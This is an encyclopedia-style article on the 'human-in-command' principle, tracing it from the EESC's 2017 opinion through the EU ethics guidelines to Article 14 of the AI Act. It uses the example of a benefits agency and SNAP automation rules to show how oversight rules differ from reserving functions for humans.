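# Human-in-command and proposals to reserve critical functions of society for human decision-makers

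## Overseeing decisions and reserving functions

Human-in-command is the principle that people should decide whether, when and how to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, choose which tasks to give it, and keep the power to withdraw it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union, adopted the phrase in a 2017 opinion. In the accompanying EESC press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, Catelijne Muller, the member responsible for the opinion, explained that the principle covers both technical control and decisions about "what tasks we transfer to AI".

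Many laws and policies require less than that. They let the system operate as long as a person approves its decisions, or monitors it and can step in. Others reserve whole tasks for humans, such as sentencing a defendant or ordering a nuclear strike.

A decision-level rule requires a human to take part in individual decisions that an AI system makes or prepares. A reserved function is a task or office that a rule leaves to humans, however well a machine could do it. The two can look alike from outside because a person signs the decision in either case, but improvements in the machine affect them differently. If the human check exists to catch errors, the case for it weakens once the machine errs less often than the checker. A function is usually reserved for another reason, for instance that the person who decides must answer to voters or a court, and that reason still applies when the software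 improves.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The idea of a person "in the loop" predates the current debate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's corrections become training data. In the weapons debate, the phrase had a fairly strict sense. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command".

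The European Commission names three approaches to human oversight in its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the definitions. Human-in-the-loop means that people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the drafters thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it while it runs. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social and legal effects, and can decide when and how to use it, including not using it at all in a given situation.

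The first of these definitions is ambiguous on an important point, because ordinary usage covers both being able to intervene in every decision and having to approve every decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to separate the two by the person's causal role. On their account, a person is in the loop only if no decision can take effect without that person's contribution, and is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default while the person can prevent or change them. They call the first position a gate and the second a switch. An established scale of automation places the two only one level apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. If the official responsible for a refusal of benefits is off sick, the letter is not sent at level 5, but at level 6 it is sent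 once the time to veto runs out.

An approval gate can also be worthless if the person responsible for it clicks "approve" on everything without evaluating it. Baum and Laux point out that this person is in the loop but is not an overseer. They define an overseer as someone with the preparation and position to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, as calling for this capacity rather than a signature.

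Human-in-command has also drifted in meaning. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes it as humans having "the final say", even where the AI performs autonomously. Read narrowly, a final say is power over the system's outputs. A person can have it without being able to refuse to adopt the system or take it out of service later, and those powers distinguish human-in-command from the other two roles. Human-in-command does not reserve any function for humans either, because the people in command may well decide to hand over nearly everything to AI.

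### Four rules for one benefits agency

Take an agency that pays a benefit to people on low incomes and buys an AI system to assess claims. The system reads each application, compares it with tax and payroll records, and marks the claim as payable or not. A legislature that worries about wrongful refusals could write any of these rules:

- **Approval.** An official must approve each refusal before it goes out.
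- **Monitoring.** An official must watch the system while it runs and may correct or stop it.
- **Choice of use.** The agency, or the legislature itself, decides whether AI assesses claims at all, and may reverse the decision.
- **Reserved refusals.** Only officials refuse claims. The system may gather and compare documents, but it may not turn anyone down.

The approval rule means that no claim is refused without a person seeing it. An official has a chance to notice if the payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name, and the claimant has a named official to complain about. How useful that chance is depends on what the official does with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits caseworkers. According to its entry in an algorithm register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, the tool decides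 nothing automatically and caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers and their managers may take the tool's output for neutral fact. The paper analyses how the safeguard could fail but does not count wrongful refusals. Research on human reviewers gives the worry some support.

The approval rule also does not cover claims that fail without a refusal. A system that keeps asking for one more document can wear a claimant out, and the claim then lapses without any decision for the official to approve. An official who sees forty files a day will also not easily notice that the system treats irregular earnings wrongly in all of them. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, adds that front-line officials could once soften a rule for a person in unusual trouble, whereas a rule in code softens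 only when somebody redesigns the system.

Monitoring is better suited to errors that affect many files. An official who watches refusal rates can see them jump among the self-employed after a software update, and a few people can monitor many claims this way. They will miss a single wrong refusal, however, because it barely changes the average. Baum and Laux distinguish live monitoring from periodic review of logs, which can change only how the system behaves in future. An audit in June helps a claimant refused in March only if someone reopens the case.

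Only the choice-of-use rule addresses whether the agency should have the system. It stops a vendor or a department from settling that question through procurement, and it allows partial use, such as letting AI approve claims but never assess doubtful ones. But once use is approved, the rule alone does not protect claimants. It also assumes that the approval can later be reversed.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat government use of AI as delegation and ask, among other things, whether a government can take the task back. In one of their two scenarios about a welfare agency, a human supervisor must officially approve every benefit decision, but staff cuts have left so few officers that most approvals involve no real review. In the other, the agency has dismissed many of its assessors. When the AI makes systematic errors with self-employed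 applicants, nobody left has the expertise to find the cause, and returning to human assessment is nearly impossible because the qualified people are gone.

Together, the two produce an agency in which a person signs every refusal, as the approval rule requires, but which can no longer operate without the system. An inspector who checked signatures would find nothing wrong. In the terms set out above, the agency has a human in the loop but, for practical purposes, nobody in command, because if the legislature used its legal right to switch the system off, claims would immediately stop being assessed.

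Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react to such scenarios. Each of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read one description each of tax, welfare and bail administration and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt that control was slipping away. The average was 4.14 when human officials did the work, 5.36 when AI decisions were hard to contest and human approval had become a formality, and 5.43 when the state had become dependent on the system. The last two scenarios therefore troubled respondents about equally. The descriptions were not neutral, though (the dependency scenario for welfare has experts warning of "a dangerous dependency"), and the survey measures attitudes to invented agencies, not how often real agencies reach these conditions.

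Reversing automation can be slow and expensive. Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of recipients. Dedyaev reports that a single administrative decision started it, but undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement, and even then it was only partly dismantled. He attributes this to routine political pressure to keep control systems, much more than to lost skills. Money saved and violations detected can be counted within a budget cycle, while avoided hardship is difficult to show. He chose his six cases to trace a mechanism, not as a representative sample. Still, MiDAS suggests that a right to withdraw can be weak even where the staff to replace the system might be found.

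Reserving refusals to officials helps an agency keep the capacity to decide claims itself, because it must employ people who know how to assess them. It would need those people if it ever gave up the automated system. Officials can still be slow, inconsistent or unjust. The rule also requires policing the line between handing over the power to decide, which counts as delegation, and handing over preparatory work, which does not. An official who receives a file with the discrepancies already marked has received something close to a decision. If officials see only the files the system has marked, their skill will narrow to agreeing or disagreeing with it.

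AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, make it harder to draw the line between overseeing decisions and reserving functions. In a benefits agency, an agent might write to the claimant, query the employer, weigh the reply and draft the letter, making dozens of small choices that lead to the one decision an official signs. Baum and Laux observe that a person's role depends on which process one looks at. In their example of a self-driving vehicle, the same person must confirm a lane change, can override the route, and has no time to intervene in emergency braking. They expect that agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor and correct them, but that limits people set beforehand could still work. Such an autonomy limit restricts what the agent may do without human authorisation. For example, it may be allowed to request documents but not to close a claim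 because they failed to arrive.

### Four questions, and a real programme

Any rule of this sort raises four questions: what it reserves, to whom, how anyone would notice a breach, and what it costs to keep. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-aid program that states administer under the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), provides fairly detailed answers.

USDA's *Core Requirements* for SNAP reserve applicant interviews and eligibility decisions for state merit-system staff, meaning civil servants employed under merit standards. The underlying regulation, in the eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements*, bars volunteers and other people outside the state agency from conducting the interviews. USDA also forbids staff outside the merit system to enter data in any field that could affect a household's eligibility. Its *Use of Advanced Automation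 in SNAP* (2025) describes a bot in Georgia that may "prepare, but not certify" certain renewals. The bot fills in the information and flags mismatches, and a civil servant then reviews the case. Some bots do act without prior review. In Texas, one compares death records with the eligibility system and, on a perfect match, automatically sends a notice of adverse action to a one-person household. A mistaken death record could presumably trigger a notice before any official had reviewed the case.

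The requirement reserves certification for civil servants, a narrower group than human beings. In May 2026, USDA told states in *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) that it was reviewing the requirement in light of new federal staffing guidance, and invited them to propose trials in which other personnel certify cases. If a contractor certified a household, a human would still make the decision, but the function would no longer belong to the civil service.

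SNAP relies largely on state reports to detect breaches. States must notify USDA of major changes, including substantially greater reliance on automation for work that merit staff used to do, and they need approval before using AI. A request for approval must explain how the technology will affect the duties of merit staff and how the state would audit individual actions if a claimant appeals. These requirements should reveal new systems, but they are less likely to expose a caseworker who certifies whatever the bot has prepared, because the record would look the same as if the caseworker had read the file.

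The cost is mostly salaries, and states are paying more of it. CBS News' *Millions of Americans are losing SNAP benefits* (2026) reports that from October 2026 states pay 75% of the programme's administrative costs, up from 50%. From October 2027, states with high payment error rates must also cover up to 15% of benefits. Neither charge comes from the merit-staff rule, but they make it more expensive for states to employ people and riskier to let them make mistakes. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states have responded by spending millions of dollars on untested AI that scans applications for likely errors before benefits go out. Officials can still certify applications under such a system, but the AI selects which ones they check again.

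## The 2017 opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the institutions that make EU law. Its members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups, such as consumer and farming associations. The Commission, the Council and the Parliament must consult it on some subjects, and it may also issue opinions on its own initiative. Its opinions are not binding. By its own count, the EESC issues between 160 and 190 opinions and reports a year.

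In September 2016 the Committee decided to write an opinion on artificial intelligence on its own initiative, rather than in response to a draft law. The rapporteur, or member in charge of the text, was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer in the Workers' Group, which consists of national trade union representatives. The section responsible for the single market approved her text on 4 May 2017, and the full assembly adopted it on 31 May by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. According to a background note on WiredGov, it was the Committee's first opinion on AI. City AM's *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society* credited the findings to the Workers' Group, but the opinion is that of the whole Committee.

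### What the members voted for

The EU's Official Journal published the opinion on 31 August 2017 in several languages. The Polish version is the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). The opinion begins with fourteen numbered conclusions and recommendations, then sets out the reasoning topic by topic, from ethics to warfare.

In paragraph 1.6, the Committee recommends a human-in-command approach, under which the development of AI is responsible, safe and useful, and, in the English wording of a later position paper, EESC (2019), "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". The opinion repeats this principle almost word for word in paragraph 3.42.

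On its own, the formula concerns machines that are already running. The benefits agency described earlier would satisfy it if an official could halt the software, even if nobody had asked whether the agency should buy it. The translators also seem to have understood the formula as being about control. The Polish version explains "human-in-command" as an approach based on human control. The German version, in the *Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union* (2017), omits the English phrase and has only the adjective *menschenkontrolliert*, "controlled by humans".

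In paragraph 3.12, at the end of a passage on transparency, the EESC asks for it to be established which decision-making processes people can entrust to AI, which they cannot, and when human intervention should be desirable or required. This comes nearer to reserving functions for humans than the human-in-command formula does, because it asks for a division of tasks. But the Committee does not say who should decide this division, and it left the point out of the recommendations at the front of the opinion. It was more specific about safety in paragraph 3.8, which calls for policymakers, AI and safety specialists, companies and civil society organisations to jointly set the requirements that a system must meet before anyone may use it.

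In the EESC's press release, Muller extended the principle to "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including whether AI should perform certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions. The 159 members voted on the opinion, not the press release, and in the adopted text only paragraph 3.12 and a few remarks about work support her wider reading.

### At work, and against superintelligence

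According to the same press release, forecasts of the share of jobs that AI would eliminate over the following twenty years ranged from 5% to 100%, and Muller thought AI was more likely to take over parts of jobs than whole jobs. The opinion therefore favours "augmented intelligence", in which people work with machines instead of being replaced by them. In paragraph 3.25 the EESC asks employers to involve workers in developing such systems, so that the systems are useful and workers keep enough autonomy and control, as well as satisfaction and pleasure in their work. It puts "human-in-command" in brackets after "autonomy and control", and does the same in paragraph 3.27, where it calls for teaching everyone from an early age how to work with AI.

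Command in this sense belongs to the individual worker. A warehouse worker who can override the software's proposed route has some command, even if the company installed the software without asking anyone and uses it to time the worker's breaks. In paragraph 3.23 the Committee warns about the tracking of staff, algorithms that set and allocate work with no human involved, and the loss of important skills. But paragraph 3.25 would not oblige an employer to include workers in the design process.

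Paragraph 3.24 extends beyond the single workplace. In its Dutch text, the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017) says that technology does not merely happen to people. Governments and the social partners (employers' organisations and unions) can determine how AI develops and how firms use it, and the Committee urges them to do so, considering what people want to keep doing as well as what AI can do. In paragraph 3.26 the Committee applies the same idea to training budgets, saying that some of the money should go to tasks that people would like a human to keep performing. Both passages rest on what people want. People may still want a human to do a task after machines get better at it, just as the reasons for reserving a function may still hold. The Committee never gives an example of a task that people want to keep.

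The Committee's texts are also inconsistent on this point. In the Polish version of paragraph 1.11, it recommends developing skills that AI will not or cannot take over, which is a forecast. The corresponding advice in its 2019 position paper concerns skills that AI "will not or should not acquire", where "should not" expresses a choice.

The Committee also offers human-in-command as its answer to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intellect. Paragraph 3.41 of the opinion gives Stephen Hawking's view that general AI, which could do any intellectual task a human can, would mean the end of humanity because it would then develop faster than people could follow. Some experts therefore want a kill switch or reset button. The Committee neither endorses nor rejects this idea, and recommends human-in-command in the next paragraph.

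Those experts doubt that people will be able to keep control of AI, and recommending that people keep control does not address that doubt. The recommendation is a stronger response to concerns about work, because a law can make an employer bargain with staff but cannot stop a system that is beyond human control.

The Committee considered the discussion of superintelligence important, but wrote in paragraphs 1.3 and 3.42 that this discussion was overshadowing the debate about present uses of AI. It asked a wide range of people, from policymakers to philosophers, to watch for "game-changers", but set no threshold at which anyone would have to act. The game-changers include leaps in ability that could signal the arrival of general AI, heavy job losses with no new jobs in sight, and system failures.

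### The argument against legal personality

Earlier in 2017 the European Parliament had suggested exploring a legal status for robots. COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, quotes the proposal that robots become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Robohub's *Livestream* (2017), a notice published on the day of the plenary, announced that members would express conflicting views, especially on this question.

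The Committee opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI, arguing in paragraph 3.33 of its opinion that it would create an unacceptable moral hazard. A manufacturer that has to pay when its delivery robot injures a pedestrian, for example, has an incentive to test the robot before selling it and to correct it afterwards as it keeps learning. If the robot itself is liable, the manufacturer no longer bears the risk and loses this incentive. The Committee added that people could abuse such a legal form, presumably by placing a robot between themselves and their creditors.

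Defenders of electronic personality can point out that companies are also legal persons and that their owners have limited liability. The Committee replies that there is always a natural person responsible behind a company. This reply is too simple, because shareholders with limited liability do not have to pay the company's debts, and the victims of a bankrupt company may find nobody who will. Still, a company has directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish, while a robot would have none unless the law appointed a human to act for it.

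The incentive argument also depends on who funds the robot. A law could require manufacturers to pay into a fund for each robot, and to pay more after every accident. They would then bear the risk again, but the electronic person would add little beyond a place to keep the money. The Committee proposes instead that lawmakers first examine whether existing rules on product liability, strict liability and fault cover the problem, and look for new solutions only if they do not.

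Others reached the same conclusion for different reasons. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports on an open letter in which robotics and AI experts called the plans "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and warned that they could breach human rights. COMECE argues that responsibility presupposes a capacity for freedom, which is more than autonomy. A perfectly designed compensation fund would answer the Committee's objection but not COMECE's. The Committee repeated its position in 2019, and ActuIA, an AI news site, reports that it did so again at a plenary session in 2020.

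Keeping liability with people and companies gives human command a legal consequence, because whoever builds or uses a machine cannot pass the blame to it. But liability applies after the harm is done, and it gives nobody the power to refuse or withdraw the machine.

### Applying the principle

Autonomous weapons are the only use of AI that the Committee proposes to ban. In paragraph 1.14 it supports the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban, and asks that United Nations talks also cover AI in cyberwarfare. In paragraph 3.39 it repeats this support but, more cautiously, describes a ban as deserving serious examination. The Committee does not define an autonomous weapon, so it is unclear which decisions a soldier would still have to make.

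The opinion gives no other function even this much protection. Suppose that a hospital buys software that decides which patients get an intensive-care bed, and a nurse objects that this breaches the human-in-command principle. Under paragraph 1.6, the hospital complies if its staff can overrule the software or switch it off. Under paragraph 3.12, someone should first have decided whether AI may make such decisions at all, but the hospital, the health ministry and the parliament could each claim that role. Muller's press statement leaves the choice "up to us", which might also include the patients. Even if the nurse were right, the opinion provides no way for her to complain and no penalty for the hospital. The Committee is advisory and cannot impose penalties, but it could have recommended them to bodies that can.

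Such an opinion takes effect only if other institutions adopt its ideas. Muller, the rapporteur, said that they did, though she was assessing her own success. EU Reporter quotes her as saying that the Commission's decision in March 2018 to set up an expert group fully took on board the Committee's requests, including one for a European ethical code. *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (Solal, 2018) reports that in June she said the Commission had taken her suggestions into account "almost 100%".

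Solal also describes a test that Muller wanted in legal texts and that would partly fill the gap in paragraph 3.12. If the risk is high, a human decides, possibly with a machine's help. Otherwise the machine may decide, provided that a human can explain its reasons, and this is what she now meant by a human being "in command". A legislature could work with this test more easily than with the 2017 formula. But because the test ties the human role to risk, it would not protect tasks that people want to keep for other reasons. In its later opinion on the AI Act, the EESC asked more directly for "certain decisions to remain the prerogative of humans".

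The human-in-command principle has not settled whether the EU needs new law on AI at work, and the Committee divided over the question in January 2025. The majority's opinion, the EESC's *Pro-worker AI*, says that legislation should close gaps in the protection of workers and keep humans in control in all human-machine interactions. The Employers' Group proposed a counter-opinion, which was defeated by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, according to BIA's *EESC EMPLOYERS' GROUP LODGES COUNTER-OPINION*. In it (EESC, 2025), the employers argue that EU legislation on AI already follows the human-in-command principle, and regret that the Commission is considering new law. Unions cite the same principle as a reason for new law. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the European Trade Union Confederation wants the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to include the principle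 and a right of challenge for workers.

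## From human-in-command to human oversight in European rules

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. They came from companies such as Google, Airbus and Bosch, and from trade unions, consumer groups and universities. Muller, who had the EESC as one of her two affiliations, was among them and so had a chance to carry the human-in-command principle into another document. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission asked the experts to write ethics guidelines for people and organisations that build or use AI, and policy recommendations for EU institutions and national governments.

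This division affected human-in-command because guidelines for practitioners could leave each operator to decide whether to use AI, but could not settle the question for society. A company can decide whether to use AI for its own hiring, for example, but not whether companies in general should.

### The December 2018 draft

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) does not use the phrase "human-in-command". Its nearest equivalent is the fourth of ten requirements, "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". Under this requirement, more autonomous systems need more testing and stricter governance, and people should intervene more or earlier when a system has a greater effect on society. People who use an AI system at work should also be free to depart from its recommendations.

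The draft ends with a checklist for organisations. On autonomy, the experts ask whether there is a process for human control at each stage "if needed", whether self-learning systems have a stop button, and who in the organisation verifies that people keep ultimate responsibility. The benefits agency could answer all these questions well without having considered whether software should assess claims.

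Elsewhere the experts went further and, under the principle of autonomy, gave consumers and users the right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to opt out and to withdraw. They also wanted public bodies to routinely offer citizens an opt-out from automated processing of their data. A footnote adds a right to decide "individually and collectively" how AI systems operate at work, which is close to what the EESC had wanted for employees in 2017.

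These rights give the choice to the people the system affects. A claimant who opted out could have a person assess her claim, while the agency went on using the system for everyone else. But an opt-out protects only those who know about it and feel able to use it, and a claimant who needs the money urgently may not risk a slower queue. It also doesn't guarantee that the agency will still employ enough assessors for those who do opt out.

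The experts disagreed about how much concern particular uses of AI should raise. They listed identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, mass scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons, and asked the public for help. They wrote that what can be done with AI must be balanced against what should be done, but they proposed no general way to decide. They also disagreed about a passage on longer-term dangers, including general AI that improves itself. Smuha reports that the public's comments on general AI were just as divided.

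### One mechanism among three

The consultation lasted six weeks and drew more than 500 comments. During that time, the European Economic and Social Committee published its January 2019 position paper, which called for a guarantee of the human-in-command approach. The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, included the phrase "human-in-command". The phrase likely reached the guidelines through Muller's seat in the group and the Committee's campaign, though neither shows who proposed the wording.

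The final version has seven requirements instead of ten, and the first is "human agency and oversight". Under it, the experts listed human-in-command alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. They defined human-in-command as "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its broader effects on society, and "the ability to decide when and how to use the system in any particular ...". They said this can include deciding not to use AI in a particular situation, setting how much discretion people keep, or making sure that people can override the system.

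The guidelines therefore kept the choice not to use AI, and they state it more clearly than the 2017 opinion did. But Muller's phrase in the 2017 EESC statement was "if, when and how", and the guidelines' definition drops the "if" and ties refusal to a particular situation. The definition clearly covers a hospital that switches off its triage software for a patient with a rare disease. It may also cover a hospital that decides never to buy the software, if the whole emergency department counts as a situation, but the wording does not require such a broad reading.

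A larger change was that human-in-command became optional. The EESC had treated it as the approach to AI as a whole. The guidelines list it as one of several possible mechanisms, joined by "or", and the European Commission likewise presents the three approaches as ways to achieve oversight. The benefits agency could meet the requirement through human-in-the-loop, by having an official approve each refusal, without anyone being in command in the 2017 sense.

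The experts also rewrote the draft's sliding scale. The December draft called for more testing and stricter governance as a machine's autonomy increased, while the April version called for them as human oversight decreased. This small change allows an organisation to make up for weak oversight with testing. That is sensible if oversight exists only to catch errors, but not if the person is there to answer for the decision.

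The guidelines were voluntary. Smuha explains that the experts tried to make them practical partly because signing up could otherwise become an "empty PR-exercise". The European Commission welcomed them on the day they appeared and, in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), launched a pilot phase to test how organisations could apply them.

### The Committee drops its own phrase

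The European Economic and Social Committee then gave its opinion on the Commission's plans, this time with Franca Salis-Madinier as rapporteur. The assembly adopted her text on 30 October 2019 by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. The opinion, *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (INT/887), does not mention human-in-command, although the position paper had called for a guarantee of it nine months earlier.

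The Committee instead supported "human oversight of machines, as it has already stated in previous opinions". It cited the 2017 opinion among its sources for the claim that trustworthy AI presupposes human control of machines, and so treated oversight as what it had meant all along. This makes it hard to blame the Commission alone for weakening the principle, because the Committee, which coined it, had accepted oversight in its place by the end of 2019.

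Some of the content of human-in-command remained. People must remain free to decide differently from the system, and workers must learn how to stop machines in an emergency, which the Committee called the "emergency brake principle". Employers and public administrations must inform and consult staff when they introduce AI that is likely to change how work is organised. Consultation lets staff give their views but not refuse the system, and it typically starts when management already wants that system.

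The Committee was less confident about what oversight could achieve. It warned that overseeing a system may not be enough to establish who is responsible, because machine-learning decisions are hard to explain and the systems change regularly. It wanted rules that assign responsibility to a person or a company. It also complained that the Commission had taken up several of the Committee's principles without proposing specific measures on consumer rights, security or liability.

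In a supplementary opinion on cars, attached to INT/887, the Committee's industrial-change body approved of the fact that drivers of partly automated cars can switch off the assistance and so keep control. It accepted driverless cars, where nobody can take over in this way, on the condition that they become almost 100% secure, as safe as trains or aircraft. On this view, driving does not in itself require a human. The opinion also warned that machine-learning systems could capture the skills of experienced factory workers and leave the workforce deskilled, but it did not suggest reserving any work for people for that reason.

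### The White Paper's human-only refusal

The Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI moved the discussion from voluntary guidelines to law by proposing binding requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight. It gave four examples of the forms oversight could take. A person might review and validate an output before it takes effect. The output might take effect at once, with human review available afterwards, as when software rejects a credit card application. Someone might monitor the system and be able to stop it, as with a stop button in a driverless car. Designers might also build in limits, such as making a driverless car stop operating when visibility is poor.

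None of these examples involves deciding not to use AI. The Commission illustrated the first, validating an output in advance, with the refusal of social security benefits, which it said only a human might decide. That is a stronger rule than the one it was meant to illustrate. An official can satisfy a validation requirement just by signing. But if only a human may refuse benefits, the function itself is reserved for humans, and an official who merely signs has arguably broken the rule. The Commission did not distinguish between the two rules, and the human-only refusal was not included in the law.

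### Article 14, duty by duty

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some uses and allows high-risk ones under conditions that include human oversight. Systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits are high-risk, so the benefits agency's software would fall under Article 14.

Most of Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during the period in which it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some of the measures are built in by the provider, and others are left for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. They must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* then lists what the people assigned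 to oversight must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- They must understand the system's capacities and limits, and be able to monitor it for anomalies. An official would need to know, for example, that the software handles irregular earnings badly.
- They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This duty concerns what overseers know, and an official can know about the bias and still give in to it.
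- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the software gives a claim a risk score of 80, the official should know whether that means an 80% chance of error or only a high place in a ranking.
- They must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, with a stop button or something similar.

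Another paragraph of Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, though EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work where applying it would be disproportionate. This is the only place where the article itself requires human approval before action, which Baum and Laux call a gate, and elsewhere it requires only what they call a switch.

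The duties on the list also require the provider only to make oversight possible. The provider breaches Article 14 if the official has no way to override the software, but not if she has one and never uses it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that chose a trainee who was afraid to contradict the system would have trouble meeting that requirement.

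The power not to use the system comes almost word for word from the expert group's definition of human-in-command. Article 14 omits the rest of that definition, which concerned the system as a whole and its effects on society. In the guidelines, the person in command could be the head of the agency or a minister. In Article 14, the power belongs to the official whom the agency has put in charge of a system it has already bought. She can set the software aside for one claimant or halt it when it malfunctions, but she cannot end the contract on the grounds that people should assess claims.

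Johann Laux, speaking on an Oxford Internet Institute (2026) podcast, likewise describes human oversight as how humans oversee automated systems "during their runtime". On that understanding, Article 14 does what an oversight rule should do, and whether to automate a function at all is a matter for other rules.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before they first use them. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could harm them and how people will oversee the system, and the body must report the results to the market surveillance authority. An agency could conclude from this that it should not use the system. But the Act does not require it to consider having people do the work instead, and the agency may go ahead despite bad results if it meets its other obligations.

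### Whether the principle was diluted

In September 2021, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) adopted its opinion on the Commission's draft of the Act, with Muller as rapporteur. The vote was 225 to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to the German version of the opinion, *KI-Verordnung* (2021). In the accompanying EESC press release, *AI in Europe*, Muller objected that the draft lacked "the human prerogative of decision making". She listed fields in which many decisions have a moral side or serious legal consequences, including policing, the courts, social services, housing and education, and asked whether Europe was really ready to let AI replace human decisions in the courts. The EESC's summary of the opinion, *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, again used human-in-command, this time as the ground for reserving certain decisions to humans. In a separate opinion on the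 EU's coordinated plan for AI, the European Economic and Social Committee (2021) asked only that people "remain in control of decision-making".

The Committee objected to the draft's approach of listing high-risk uses and setting conditions for them. It argued that this approach lets anyone who meets the conditions go ahead and presumes that AI can largely replace human decisions, so listing a contested practice could make it look normal. Its examples were emotion recognition, dismissing workers on the basis of AI assessments, and software that tracks students' eyes and keystrokes during exams.

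This objection is persuasive about benefits and dismissals. Before the Act, someone could argue that software should not judge whether to dismiss a worker. Now the employer can answer that lawmakers considered that use and set conditions for it. The counter-argument is that employers were already buying such systems, and a list at least imposes duties on them. Both can be true, and which effect is larger depends on whether many employers would have avoided these systems without the Act.

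Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 5 does decide whether AI may be used. It bans some practices outright, including AI that manipulates people in harmful ways and the building of face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. In banning these practices, the EU's legislators used the power that human-in-command describes, on everyone's behalf. They also moved closer to the Committee's position. The 2021 draft banned social scoring only by or on behalf of public authorities, but the final ban covers private organisations too, as the Committee wanted. The final Act forbids emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and lets people complain to the supervising authority, which was part of the redress the Committee had requested. The use of AI in dismissals and exam monitoring stayed on the high-risk list.

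Still, not every ban on an AI practice reserves that function for people. Legislators banned social scoring with AI, and presumably did not want officials to score citizens by hand either. The ban on emotion recognition at work comes closer to doing so, because a manager may still guess from an applicant's face that he is nervous but may not use software for this. The closest is the ban on using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. AI may support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts, so the law leaves the judgment with a person.

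Recital 61 of the EU AI Act says that AI can support judges but not replace them, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". This is the Act's clearest reservation of a function for humans, and it is based on judicial independence rather than error rates. But a recital explains a law without creating obligations. The binding text classifies AI that helps judges research and interpret the facts and the law as high-risk, so Article 14's requirement of human oversight applies. If a member state let software decide small claims, a claimant could cite the recital to support her reading of another rule, such as the right to an independent tribunal, but could not sue on the recital alone. Italy has since put a rule for judges into a statute.

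Muller was right that the Act contains no general human prerogative, though the reply shows that its legislators did settle the question for particular practices. Article 14 is clearly weaker than her 2017 statement, with its "if, when and how". But the opinion that the Committee adopted in 2017 mostly asked that people keep control of machines, and Article 14 requires this in more detail than the opinion did. A provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). For a breach of Article 5, the limits are €35 million and 7%. The request in paragraph 3.12 of the opinion, to establish which decisions people can entrust to AI and which they cannot, never became law. Article 5 settles this for a few practices, and no EU body has to assess the rest, although the Commission must review the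 list of prohibitions every year.

### What applies now

Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

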